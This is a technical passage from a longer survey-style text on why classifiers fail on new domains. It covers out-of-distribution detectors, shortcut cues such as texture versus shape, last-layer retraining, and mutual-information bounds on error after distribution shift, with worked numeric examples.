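The Mahalanobis result of 51.5% fits the collapse theory better. In this network, the last layer's features barely helped the detector, while adding the earlier layers made detection almost perfect. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which often differ between domains. The comparison is a little unfair, because the all-layer detector learned to weight the layers from validation data that included OOD images. But weighting can't create a signal that is missing from every layer, so the earlier layers must have contained enough information to recognise the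 OOD images.

The all-layer detector had much more trouble detecting slides of a different tumour type when they came from the same laboratory and scanner as the training slides. It seems to depend heavily on how the image looks, which helps little when only the disease is new.

*OpenMIBOOD* also found that the ranking of detectors depends on the kind of data. Detectors based on features tend to do better on medical images, while those based on class scores tend to do better on ImageNet. Studies that test narrow classifiers with softmax confidence alone are therefore likely to understate how well those classifiers could do with a more suitable detector.

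Training a classifier on a thousand varied classes isn't enough to make detectors based on its class scores reliable. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the normal data, and these detectors, including softmax confidence and energy, had an average FPR@95 of over 60%. Softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 38.9% in Domain Bench, but the foreign images were different, so we can't conclude that ImageNet classifiers are worse. Striped textures were about as hard for the ImageNet detectors as textures were for the colon classifier.

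Li and colleagues think these detectors struggle because softmax confidence reflects how strongly the classifier's output points to one known class over the others, not whether the image belongs to any of them. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so confidence is rightly low even though the photograph is normal. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, such detectors had an AUROC of around 60%.

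Distance detectors have the other problem, which is that the network may never learn the features they need. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost overlapped the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. Nothing in the training had rewarded the network for telling cats from dogs. The collapse argument relies on the same intuition, which works well here, but the missing features in this experiment are those of a class, not of a shared domain.

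The failure also occurs with text. Li and colleagues tested detectors based on the uncertainty of a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own data, but the detectors accepted over 95% of examples from a second dataset of the same kind and over 92% from a question-answering dataset. The first result may be less worrying because the second dataset uses the same three labels, so a user could want its examples accepted, provided the model labels them correctly.

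Performance improves only slowly as models get larger. Even with a giant version of DINOv2, Li and colleagues' linear oracle had an error (one minus its AUROC) of more than 5% on the hardest images, and the standard detectors did worse.

Another remedy is to show the classifier some foreign images during training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It learned to put bottles and cans in the third class, but it often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like keyboards and porcupines. They also tried outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a large set of foreign images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most of the datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also made the network less accurate on familiar classes,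 and accuracy on shifted versions of those classes fell by more than 10%.

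## When several cues predict the label, which does the classifier use?

The collapse theorem concerns features that are independent of the label. But classification errors after a shift often involve features that predicted the label in training and no longer do.

### A tie that mutual information can't break

Suppose the two classes are balls and boxes, equally common. In training, every ball is striped and every box is dotted, so shape and texture each predict the label perfectly. In the new domain, shape still determines the label but texture is random. A classifier that uses shape is 100% accurate there, and one that uses texture is 50% accurate.

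On the training data, a representation Z that keeps only shape has 1 bit of information about the image and 1 bit about the label, and so does one that keeps only texture. The bottleneck objective I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) equals 1 − β for both, so no choice of β favours either. As with the colour-blind and colour-sensitive encoders, nothing in the training data distinguishes the two, because the striped images are exactly the images of balls.

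Dropping shape loses no label information in training, because texture carries the same bit. Keeping both cues adds no entropy. Only two combinations occur in training (striped ball and dotted box), so the pair also has 1 bit of entropy. Shape alone, texture alone, and the pair are therefore all minimal and sufficient representations.

The two cues no longer tie if texture matches the label only 90% of the time. Texture then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the label, so the objective is 1 − 0.53β for texture and 1 − β for shape. Shape has the lower value for every positive β. Keeping both would add about 0.47 bits to I(X;Z) but no information about the label. Minimising the bottleneck objective therefore favours shape, the cue that survives the shift, but real networks often rely on texture.

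Researchers call a cue like texture a *shortcut*, or spurious cue, and call the cue that keeps working on new domains the *core* cue. The two can also be almost equally informative about the label in real data. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that core and spurious features had similar mutual information with the label in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions.

### Networks often take the easier cue

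In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained four standard image networks on pictures with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph underneath. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the class. A network trained on the photographs alone was 95.4% accurate, but the four networks trained on the combined pictures relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced their performance to chance.

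This also makes unusual inputs harder to detect. An image of the digit 1 above a car should be flagged, but the network's softmax confidence would be about the same as for a normal image.

Shah and colleagues call this tendency *simplicity bias*. They measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that cue alone. In another experiment, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and each of many complex cues was always right. Small networks used only the simple cue and reached about 95% test accuracy, even though they learned the complex cues perfectly when the simple one was absent.

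Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar trade-off. They gave networks an easy cue, which a linear classifier could read, and a hard one that required computing an XOR. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks already relied more on the easy cue when it matched only 80% of the time. If the labels are equally common, the easy cue then has about half as much information about the label as the hard one (0.28 bits compared with 0.53).

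Hermann and Lampinen also trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties predicted the label perfectly. After training, one of those two was always much easier to read from the network's features than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same when a linear classifier read them from the untrained network. Training sometimes made the less readable property even harder to read, although it predicted the label perfectly.

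In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues suppressed one type of cue at a time and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Medical-imaging models depended more on colour, and satellite-image models more on texture. Texture therefore isn't always the easy cue, and for a colon-slide classifier, stain colour may be the shortcut to worry about.

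### Why the easier cue wins

One reason is that a cue learned early weakens the training signal for the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation*. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and let an image's margin m be its label times the classifier's score. Under log loss, the gradient with respect to the margin has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m is 0 but only 0.007 when m is 5. Once texture has brought the margin to 5, the image's training signal for learning shape is about one seventy-fifth as strong as it was at a margin of 0.

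*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with points in a plane. Moving the training points slightly made the classes separable along one axis, and the network then ignored the other axis. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that the network at first learns the shortcut faster than the core cue.

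The strength of a cue's signal also matters. Let s and t be shape and texture, each equal to the label in training, and suppose that the texture signal is three times as strong:

score = a·s + b·(3t).

If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises b three times as fast as a. Texture then contributes nine times as much to the score as shape, because both its weight and its signal are three times as large. After the shift, texture determines the prediction whenever the two cues disagree, which is on half the images. Accuracy is 50%, the same as if the classifier had no access to shape. Further training increases both weights but doesn't change their ratio.

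In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that this can happen even when only the core cue predicts the label perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label, and another, ten times as large, matched it 90% of the time. The rest were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training. But even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the large input matched the label only 10% of the time.

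Puli and colleagues attribute this result to gradient descent on log loss, which tends towards the *maximum-margin* solution. That solution gives every training example a margin of at least 1 using the smallest possible weights. The large input needs only a small weight to classify 90% of the examples, and the classifier can use the noise inputs to memorize the remaining 10%. Puli and colleagues prove that if the shortcut is strong enough and there are enough noise inputs, this takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the core cue. Simplicity doesn't explain the result, because both cues are linear, and neither does incomplete optimization, because the training loss was about a billionth.

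Their remedy is to penalize large margins, which encourages the classifier to give every example the same margin. The classifier can do this with the core cue alone, whereas using the shortcut raises the margin on examples where it predicts the correct label and lowers the margin on the exceptions. They tested four such losses on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst, was 70.8% with ordinary log loss and between 75.9% and 80.5% with the new losses. The improvement is moderate, but it didn't require labelling the backgrounds of the training images.

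Ordinary training settings can also affect which cue the classifier uses. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a benefit from high learning rates in tasks where the core cue predicts the label perfectly.

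Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a compression theory that, unlike the bottleneck, can break the tie. It compresses the *rule* and the labels instead of the image. The learner chooses the rule with the lowest value of

L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed to correct its predictions.

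Suppose the texture rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 1,000. If texture matches the label 90% of the time, D is about 0.47 for texture and zero for shape. The texture rule then gives the shorter total description up to about 1,900 images, and the shape rule does beyond that. But if texture always matches the label, D is zero for both rules, and the texture rule gives the shorter total however many images we add. More data therefore helps only if it includes images whose texture doesn't match the label.

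In this theory, large datasets can also worsen performance on new domains, because they make complicated cues that are specific to the training environment worth learning. In tests with coloured, watermarked digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between cues in the order the theory predicts.

Much of this evidence comes from small networks or artificial data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly measured simplicity bias in simple models, and that its role in larger ones has been little studied.

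### Missing from the representation, or only unused?

A classifier that follows texture may have discarded the information about shape, or it may still have it in Z but give it too little weight. We can't distinguish these cases by measuring mutual information on the training images. Shape and texture match on every one of them, so a Z that contains only texture also has 1 bit of information about shape. We have to measure how much information Z has about shape on images where the two cues are independent, such as those after the shift.

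| What Z keeps | Bits about shape in training | Bits about shape after the shift | Accuracy after the shift if the last layer follows texture | Best accuracy with a new linear last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Texture and shape | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Texture, and whether the shape is the usual one for it | 1 | 1 | 50% | 75% |

In the first row, shape is *unencoded*. A new last layer can't help, so the options are to retrain the earlier layers or start from a different network. In the second row, shape is *encoded but unused*, and a new last layer is enough. Training that layer still requires some labelled images in which texture and shape disagree, because the original training images give no reason to prefer shape.

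Researchers usually test whether a representation keeps a cue by training a linear classifier, or *probe*, on the frozen features. In the third row, Z determines the shape completely, but only through an XOR, so a linear probe would make the shape look partly lost. Hermann and Lampinen checked for this problem in their experiment with easy and hard cues. Nonlinear probes recovered the neglected hard cue little better than linear ones, so that cue seems to have been mostly unencoded.

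### How much a new last layer recovers

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks encode many cues they don't use. They trained networks normally, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group, which for Waterbirds was only about 500 images.

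Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the experiments included two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and negation words are a shortcut for the label "contradiction". In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of particular social groups are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Original network | New last layer |
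|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |
| Waterbirds, without pretraining | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| CelebA, without pretraining | 39.8% | 85.0% |

The last two rows matter because the image networks in the first two had already trained on ImageNet. A new last layer on an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% on that dataset, so much of the information about birds probably came from pretraining. Waterbirds has only about 4,800 training images, which may be too few to learn good bird features from scratch. On CelebA, pretraining made little difference, so ordinary training had encoded hair colour even though the classifier relied heavily on gender.

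A stricter test used pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with networks trained from scratch. The top half was a zero or a one, and the bottom half was another digit (7 or 9), a piece of clothing (coat or dress), or a vehicle (car or truck). When each top digit always appeared with the same bottom class in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three cases, although a new last layer could often be used to identify the bottom half.

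That doesn't prove that the networks had learned the bottom half, because features that recognise zeros and ones may also be useful for other pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on the top digits alone. With a new last layer, those networks could tell 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1%, and cars from trucks with 61.4%. The networks trained on both halves did clearly better only on 7s and 9s, at 99%, so there was no sign that they had learned anything extra from the clothing or vehicle pictures.

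When just 1% of the training examples were exceptions, the networks trained on both halves beat this control on all three tasks. This helps reconcile the two sets of experiments, because Shah and colleagues' digits and photographs always matched, so their networks could fit the labels without learning about vehicles. Most benchmarks contain a few exceptions, which seem to be enough to make a network encode the core cue but not rely on it.

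Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) reached a similar conclusion about shifts between domains in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They trained networks on several domains, froze the features, and trained a new linear classifier on labelled images from both the training domains and the test domain. Its accuracy was about 10 to 15% higher than that of the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a whole network trained on all the domains. Classifiers using ImageNet features without this training were less accurate, so the training had produced useful features.

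Rosenfeld and colleagues call their procedure "cheating" because it uses labelled test-domain images, which wouldn't be available in practice. The experiment shows that a good linear rule exists, but finding it without those labels is a separate problem. Methods that train on several environments try to solve that problem.

### Where this repair falls short

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy when the new data had more exceptions to the shortcut than the original training set, and reduced it when they had fewer. Earlier studies had reported that retraining helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the original set, but that benefit disappeared when the paper's experiments controlled the balance.

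Other studies found cases where the features themselves are the problem. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), if ordinary training learns a useful feature poorly, later training for robustness can hardly recover it. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

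Kirichenko and colleagues' own ImageNet results also show that training only a new last layer has limits. On pictures whose shape and texture indicate different classes, an ordinary network predicted the class that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

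Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the layers responsible for shortcut learning. They trained pairs of networks, one on clean data and the other with some layers trained on data containing a shortcut, and compared their errors on clean images. No single group of layers accounted for the extra errors. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deeper layers mostly by losing core features. The pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt a general fix aimed at particular layers is possible.

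The clearest recent evidence that classifiers can leave useful cues unused comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They drew handwritten digits in ten textures and trained linear classifiers on ten fixed sets of features, ranging from raw pixels to the features of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. When texture was uninformative in training, average accuracy was 58.9% on test images whose texture belonged to the wrong digit. When texture always matched the digit in training, accuracy was 0.5% on those conflicting images and 98.7% on matching ones. The features were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the classifier's training data.

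With photographs of objects instead of digits, accuracy on conflicting images fell from 56.9% to 11.4% when texture always matched the label in training. Accuracy was still 44.9% when texture matched the label 75% of the time, so most of the drop came from removing the remaining exceptions.

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on the photographs, first with uninformative textures and then with textures that strongly predicted the label. Accuracy on conflicting images was 30.5% after the first stage. It fell to 4.7% after one pass through the second-stage data and to zero after 48 passes. A hospital that repairs a classifier and later fine-tunes it on its own slides could therefore quickly undo the repair if the stain on those slides predicts the diagnosis.

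## What do mutual-information bounds guarantee about error in a new domain?

The classifier that tells balls from boxes by texture can fail either because its representation Z lacks information about shape or because its last layer doesn't use that information. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) splits the error after a shift into two terms, one for each of these causes.

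### Splitting the shift and the error

Pool the training and test examples and let T record which group an example comes from. The chain rule then splits the total shift:

I(X,Y;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X).

The first term on the right measures covariate shift and the second measures concept shift. If the two groups are equally large, I(X;T) is the mixture information of the raw images.

When the texture of balls and boxes becomes random in the new domain, there are 0.31 bits of covariate shift. There is no concept shift, because shape determines the label in both domains. Federici and colleagues illustrate concept shift with a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, trained on a study that recruits only people with chest pain. At any given blood pressure, the model overestimates the cholesterol of people in general.

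They measure error as a KL divergence, KL(A‖B) = Σ A log(A/B), the average number of extra bits it costs to predict with probabilities B when the true ones are A. For an encoder without randomness,

test error = I_Q(X;Y|Z) + D_Q.

I_Q(X;Y|Z) is the information about the label that the encoder loses on test data. D_Q, the *latent test error*, is the error added when the last layer's probabilities differ from the best ones that Z allows under Q. If the encoder is random, the sum of the two is an upper limit on the test error.

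Suppose the last layer gives 99% probability to the label that its preferred cue indicates. In bits, the errors on balls and boxes are:

| What Z keeps | Cue the last layer follows | Information lost in training | Information lost on test data | Latent test error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Texture | 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| Texture and shape | Texture | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
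| Texture and shape | Shape | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first two classifiers make identical predictions, but replacing the last layer can remove only the latent test error. The first classifier would therefore still have an error of 1 bit, the same as a fifty-fifty guess.

All three encoders have zero loss on the training data, but this doesn't imply zero loss on the test data, because the two losses are averages over different images. Federici and colleagues expect that reducing the training loss will usually reduce the test loss too, because the same features tend to be informative in both. This is reasonable for many datasets, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

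By dropping shape, the encoder also turns all of the covariate shift into concept shift. Striped and dotted objects are equally common in both domains, so if Z contains only texture, I(Z;T) is zero. But every striped object is a ball in training and only half of them are balls in the new domain, so I(Y;T|Z) is 0.31 bits.

### Where the training data run out

Federici and colleagues also limit how wrong the last layer can be at a particular value z of the representation. Let J_z be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the true label probabilities in the new domain and the classifier's, and let E_z be the classifier's training error at z. Their limit is

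J_z ≤ (√(I(Y;T|Z=z)/2α) + √(E_z/2))²,

where α is the smaller of the two groups' shares of the pooled data.

This requires z to occur in both training and testing. If no training image produces z, the label probabilities at z under P are undefined, and fitting the training data does not constrain the prediction at z.

The guarantee also weakens before z disappears from training. The published formula is wrong because α should be the smaller of the two groups' shares among examples with that value of z. Suppose the training and new-domain groups are equally large overall, but only one in a thousand examples at z comes from training, and the label there is always 0 in training and always 1 in the new domain. I(Y;T|Z=z) is then 0.011 bits, so the published formula limits J_z to 0.011 bits for a classifier that fits the training data. The true value is 1 bit. Setting α to the local share of 0.001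 raises the limit to 5.7 bits, which is correct but useless because J_z can never exceed 1 bit.

Compression doesn't solve this problem. An encoder can map an unfamiliar image to a familiar z, so the formula applies. But I(Y;T|Z=z) may then be large, and calculating it requires labels from the new domain.

### A minimum error for every classifier

When the labelling rule changes, some error is unavoidable. Federici and colleagues prove that for any classifier,

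training error + test error ≥ I(Y;T|X)/(1 − α).

Both errors are averages over whole distributions. The bound follows from weighting each error by its group's share. The weighted sum equals I(Y;T|X) plus the KL divergence from the pooled label probabilities to the classifier's. That divergence can't be negative, so the weighted sum is at least I(Y;T|X). Neither share is larger than 1 − α, so dividing by 1 − α gives the bound.

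Suppose X is the same blank image every time, the two groups are equally large, and the label is always 0 in training and always 1 in the new domain. The label determines the group, so I(Y;T|X) is 1 bit. With α = ½, the minimum total error is 2 bits. A classifier that gives each label a probability of one half reaches this minimum, with an error of 1 bit in each domain. A classifier that gives label 0 a probability of 99% has an error of 0.01 bits in training and 6.64 bits in the new domain. One that fits the training data perfectly gives label 1 a probability of zero, so its error in the new domain is infinite.

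If training examples made up 90% of the pool instead, the formula would give only 0.52 bits, although the true minimum would still be 2 bits. Neither error depends on the shares, so we can always calculate the bound with equal shares. It is then exact, because predicting the pooled label probabilities attains it.

This kind of failure can occur without a bottleneck, because the formula doesn't contain Z and the same minimum applies to a network that keeps every pixel. In the blank-image case, no detector could give a warning, because the images are identical in both domains.

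The bound doesn't explain the failure on balls and boxes, though. I(Y;T|X) is zero there, so the minimum error is zero, and a classifier that uses shape achieves it. The texture classifier has an error of 3.33 bits because it uses texture instead of shape.

### Compressing images or compressing the training set

Many papers connect mutual information with lower error on new data, but they use "compression" for two different quantities. I(X;Z) measures how much the representation Z reveals about an image X, with the network's weights fixed. I(S;W) measures how much the learned weights W reveal about the training sample S, the n examples the network learned from.

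I(X;Z) and I(S;W) can each be small while the other is large. A network with fixed weights that copies its input has the largest possible I(X;Z), but its I(S;W) is zero because its weights don't depend on the sample. Now suppose a network memorizes 1,000 different images whose labels came from coin tosses, and outputs 0 for any other image. Its one-bit output has an I(X;Z) of at most 1 bit, but its weights contain at least 1,000 bits about the sample. It is 100% accurate on the training images and 50% accurate on new ones.

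For the weights, Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

|average loss on P − average training loss| ≤ √(2σ²I(S;W)/n).

The examples in S must be independent draws from P, σ describes how much the loss varies, and information is measured in nats. For error rates, σ is at most ½, so the limit becomes √(I(S;W)/(2n)). If an algorithm uses 10,000 images to choose among 1,024 classifiers, I(S;W) is at most 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. The expected error rate on new images from P is then at most 1.9 percentage points above the training error. For the memorizing network, the limit is at least 59 points, which is consistent with its actual gap of 50 points.

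I(S;W) can also be infinite even when the algorithm overfits little, as when it averages many continuous measurements. Later bounds therefore use the information between the weights and each example S_i, which *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes as giving a tighter result. For the average of 100 bell-curve measurements, I(W;S_i) is 0.005 nats. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) replaces mutual information with other measures of dependence, which tightens the bounds further in some cases.

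Bounds that use the representation took longer to get right. Shwartz-Ziv and others had conjectured in 2019 that a small I(X;Z) was enough to limit the gap between training and new data. The memorizing network shows why this fails when the encoder itself learns from the sample. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, added the missing term. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit for a learned encoder is governed by

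√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder;S))/n).

I(X;Z|Y) is the superfluous information that must vanish in the collapse proof. If the encoder is fixed in advance, for example by pretraining on other data, the second term disappears.

This supports part of Tishby and Zaslavsky's case for compression, because discarding detail within each class can reduce overfitting. But Kawaguchi and colleagues describe compression as one way to control the gap, not "the only or necessary way". They also draw training and new examples from the same distribution, so a representation could have an excellent guarantee under P and lose everything useful under Q, as the texture representation of balls and boxes does.

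In October 2026, Yang, Shi and colleagues connected the two kinds of compression in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They showed that the encoder term is at most the number of bits needed to describe the network's weights, so the correction for a learned encoder is small when the weights have a short description.

Their practical measure avoids estimating mutual information. They train a network on a growing portion of the training set, record its log loss on each new block of labels before training on that block, and add up the losses. They then subtract the final network's loss on the full training set. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this measure correlated at 0.92 with the gap in error between training and test images. An estimate of I(S;W) correlated at 0.08, and the best measure combining the encoder and representation terms at 0.72.

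Some of that success is unsurprising, because each block is new to the network when it contributes to the total, so the measure is partly a test on fresh data. The measure is useful because it needs no separate test set, but the strong correlation isn't clear evidence that compression causes good performance.

The generalization theorem that Yang, Shi and colleagues prove for training without randomness also gives no real guarantee as stated. It excludes a result only if a random split of the data into training and test images would produce it with a probability below a threshold. Suppose a network labels two training images correctly and two test images wrongly. Of the six possible splits, one puts both errors in the test set, so the probability is 1/6. The threshold is less than half of that, so the theorem doesn't exclude even this result. The same happens for any number of images. Even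 a repaired version would cover only test images from the training distribution.

### Bounds that include a shift

Wu, Manton and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning*, extended Xu and Raginsky's result to a new domain. If all training examples come from P,

average loss on Q − average training loss ≤ √(2r²(I(S;W)/n + KL(P‖Q))).

Here r plays the role of σ but describes how the loss varies under Q. P and Q are joint distributions over images and labels. More data can make the first term vanish, but the KL divergence stays the same regardless of the number of training examples.

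For error rates, r is at most ½, so once KL(P‖Q) reaches 2 nats, the limit is at least 100 percentage points and rules out no error rate. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if training includes examples that never occur in the new domain, so a classifier trained on colon slides has no guarantee on a domain that shares no images with them.

The divergence can be infinite even when the shift adds little error. Suppose half the training slides are purple and half are green, and the new hospital has only the purple kind. Green slides have zero probability there, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite. But a classifier with a 1% error rate in training has at most a 2% error rate in the new hospital, which it reaches if all its errors were on purple slides. If instead the training slides are all purple and the new hospital has equal numbers of both kinds, KL(P‖Q) is only 0.69 nats, but the classifier may be wrong on every green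 slide.

Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Transfer Generalization Gap Based on Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, avoid the infinity by comparing P and Q with a mixture of the two. In the simplest version, for error rates, the limit is

(1/n) Σ √(2J + I(W;S_i)),

where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q in nats. This J is the same quantity as the total shift I(X,Y;T) when the two groups are equally large. It can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the limit stays finite even if P and Q have no examples in common. But in that case the limit is at least 118 percentage points, which is no more useful than infinity.

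For balls and boxes, with enough training data to make the terms involving W negligible, Wu and colleagues' limit is 59 points and Jose and Simeone's is 66. The texture classifier's error rises by 50 points. The shape classifier's error doesn't rise at all, but its limits are the same, because a divergence between whole datasets doesn't depend on which cue a classifier uses. The limits therefore can't be used to choose between the two classifiers.

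A more precise bound would depend on the classifier's behaviour. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (October 2026) moves toward such a bound by replacing the single worst-case gap between two averages with a function, called a boundary, that relates one average to the other. For the hospital with only purple slides, the worst-case gap over all possible classifiers is 50 points, since a classifier could be right on every green slide and wrong on every purple one. But if a classifier's training error is known to be 1%, its test error is at most 2%. Calculating such a boundary still requires some knowledge of how P and Q differ, which someone with only training data doesn't have.

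### When matching the domains makes labelling impossible

A popular way to handle a new domain is to collect unlabelled images from it and train the encoder until Z has the same distribution in both domains. Engineers hope that a classifier that works on the training images will then work on the new ones. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that this method can fail completely.

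In their example, training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Inputs in the new domain are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 for everything between −½ and 3/2 is perfect in both domains. If the encoder adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the new ones, both fill the range from 0 to 1, and the distributions of Z match exactly. But label 1 is now in the upper half of that range for training inputs and in the lower half for new ones. Any classifier that uses Z is therefore right in one domain wherever it is wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

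The encoder has turned a covariate shift into the largest possible concept shift. The classifier fails because the encoder removed the difference between the domains, even though it kept all the information about the label within each domain.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound for two classes. Let d_Y be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (in bits) between the domains' label distributions, and d_Z the same for Z. If d_Y is at least d_Z, then

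training error rate + test error rate ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)².

Suppose 10% of the training slides and 50% of the new slides show a tumour, and Z has the same distribution in both domains. The bound is then 7.3%, but a simpler argument gives a much higher minimum. Because the distributions of Z match, the classifier must report tumours at the same rate in both domains. If that rate is 10%, it is wrong on at least 40% of the new slides. At any other rate, the error rates in the two domains still add up to at least 40%.

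The published bound is zero whenever the labels have the same frequencies in both domains, for instance when tumours are equally common in each. It is zero in the example with the shifted intervals, even though the actual total error is 100%. A bound of zero therefore doesn't mean that matching is safe.

In experiments on three digit datasets, accuracy in the new domain rose during the first few steps of matching and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, since digit frequencies differed across the datasets, but other mismatches between the domains could also have contributed. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. An ordinary classifier, trained without any images from the new domain, has no matching objective, so the theorem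 applies to it only if it happens to map both domains to similar values of Z.

### When no algorithm can learn to detect foreign inputs

Out-of-distribution detection also has impossibility results. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as *learnable* if some algorithm, given only normal training data, approaches the best possible performance as the data grow, at a guaranteed rate for every pair of normal and foreign distributions under consideration.

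If those pairs can be anything, detection isn't learnable for any family of classifiers that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting, because foreign images can overlap with normal ones. Suppose normal images are of types A and B, equally often, and 90% of the images in use are foreign. The best detector rejects type B if all the foreign images are of type B, but accepts type B if they are all of type C. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both, however much of the image its representation keeps.

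Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable for a family of classifiers that meets three conditions:

- For every possible input, some classifier in the family rejects it.
- Some classifiers in the family accept infinitely many inputs, or at least there is no limit on how many they accept.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of inputs it can divide in every possible way.

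A finite VC dimension, which standard neural networks of a fixed size have, normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable. But it is an obstacle to detection, because foreign inputs could fall in any of the gaps between normal ones, and a limited family of classifiers can't fit a boundary around all those gaps.

With fully connected networks and no overlap, however, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the result isn't much help in practice. With a single normal class, the family must contain nearly every way of dividing the possible inputs into normal and foreign. Even at 16 by 16 pixels, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible black-and-white images.

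A more realistic result assumes bounded inputs and a finite list of possible training distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each training distribution, a single classifier can come as close as desired to the best performance on normal images and on every kind of foreign image at once. This condition is plausible if the designers only need to reject images that look nothing like colon slides. It fails if some foreign images are indistinguishable from normal ones, provided the family of classifiers could classify either group perfectly alone.

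*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition by distinguishing uniform from non-uniform learnability. Non-uniform learnability usually means that the amount of data needed can depend on the case. Under the relaxed definition, several of the negative results become positive, but detection is still not always learnable, even without overlap.

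These worst-case theorems show that no algorithm works for every foreign distribution, but they don't determine how well a particular detector does on digits or chest X-rays.

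## Can discarding information help in a new domain?

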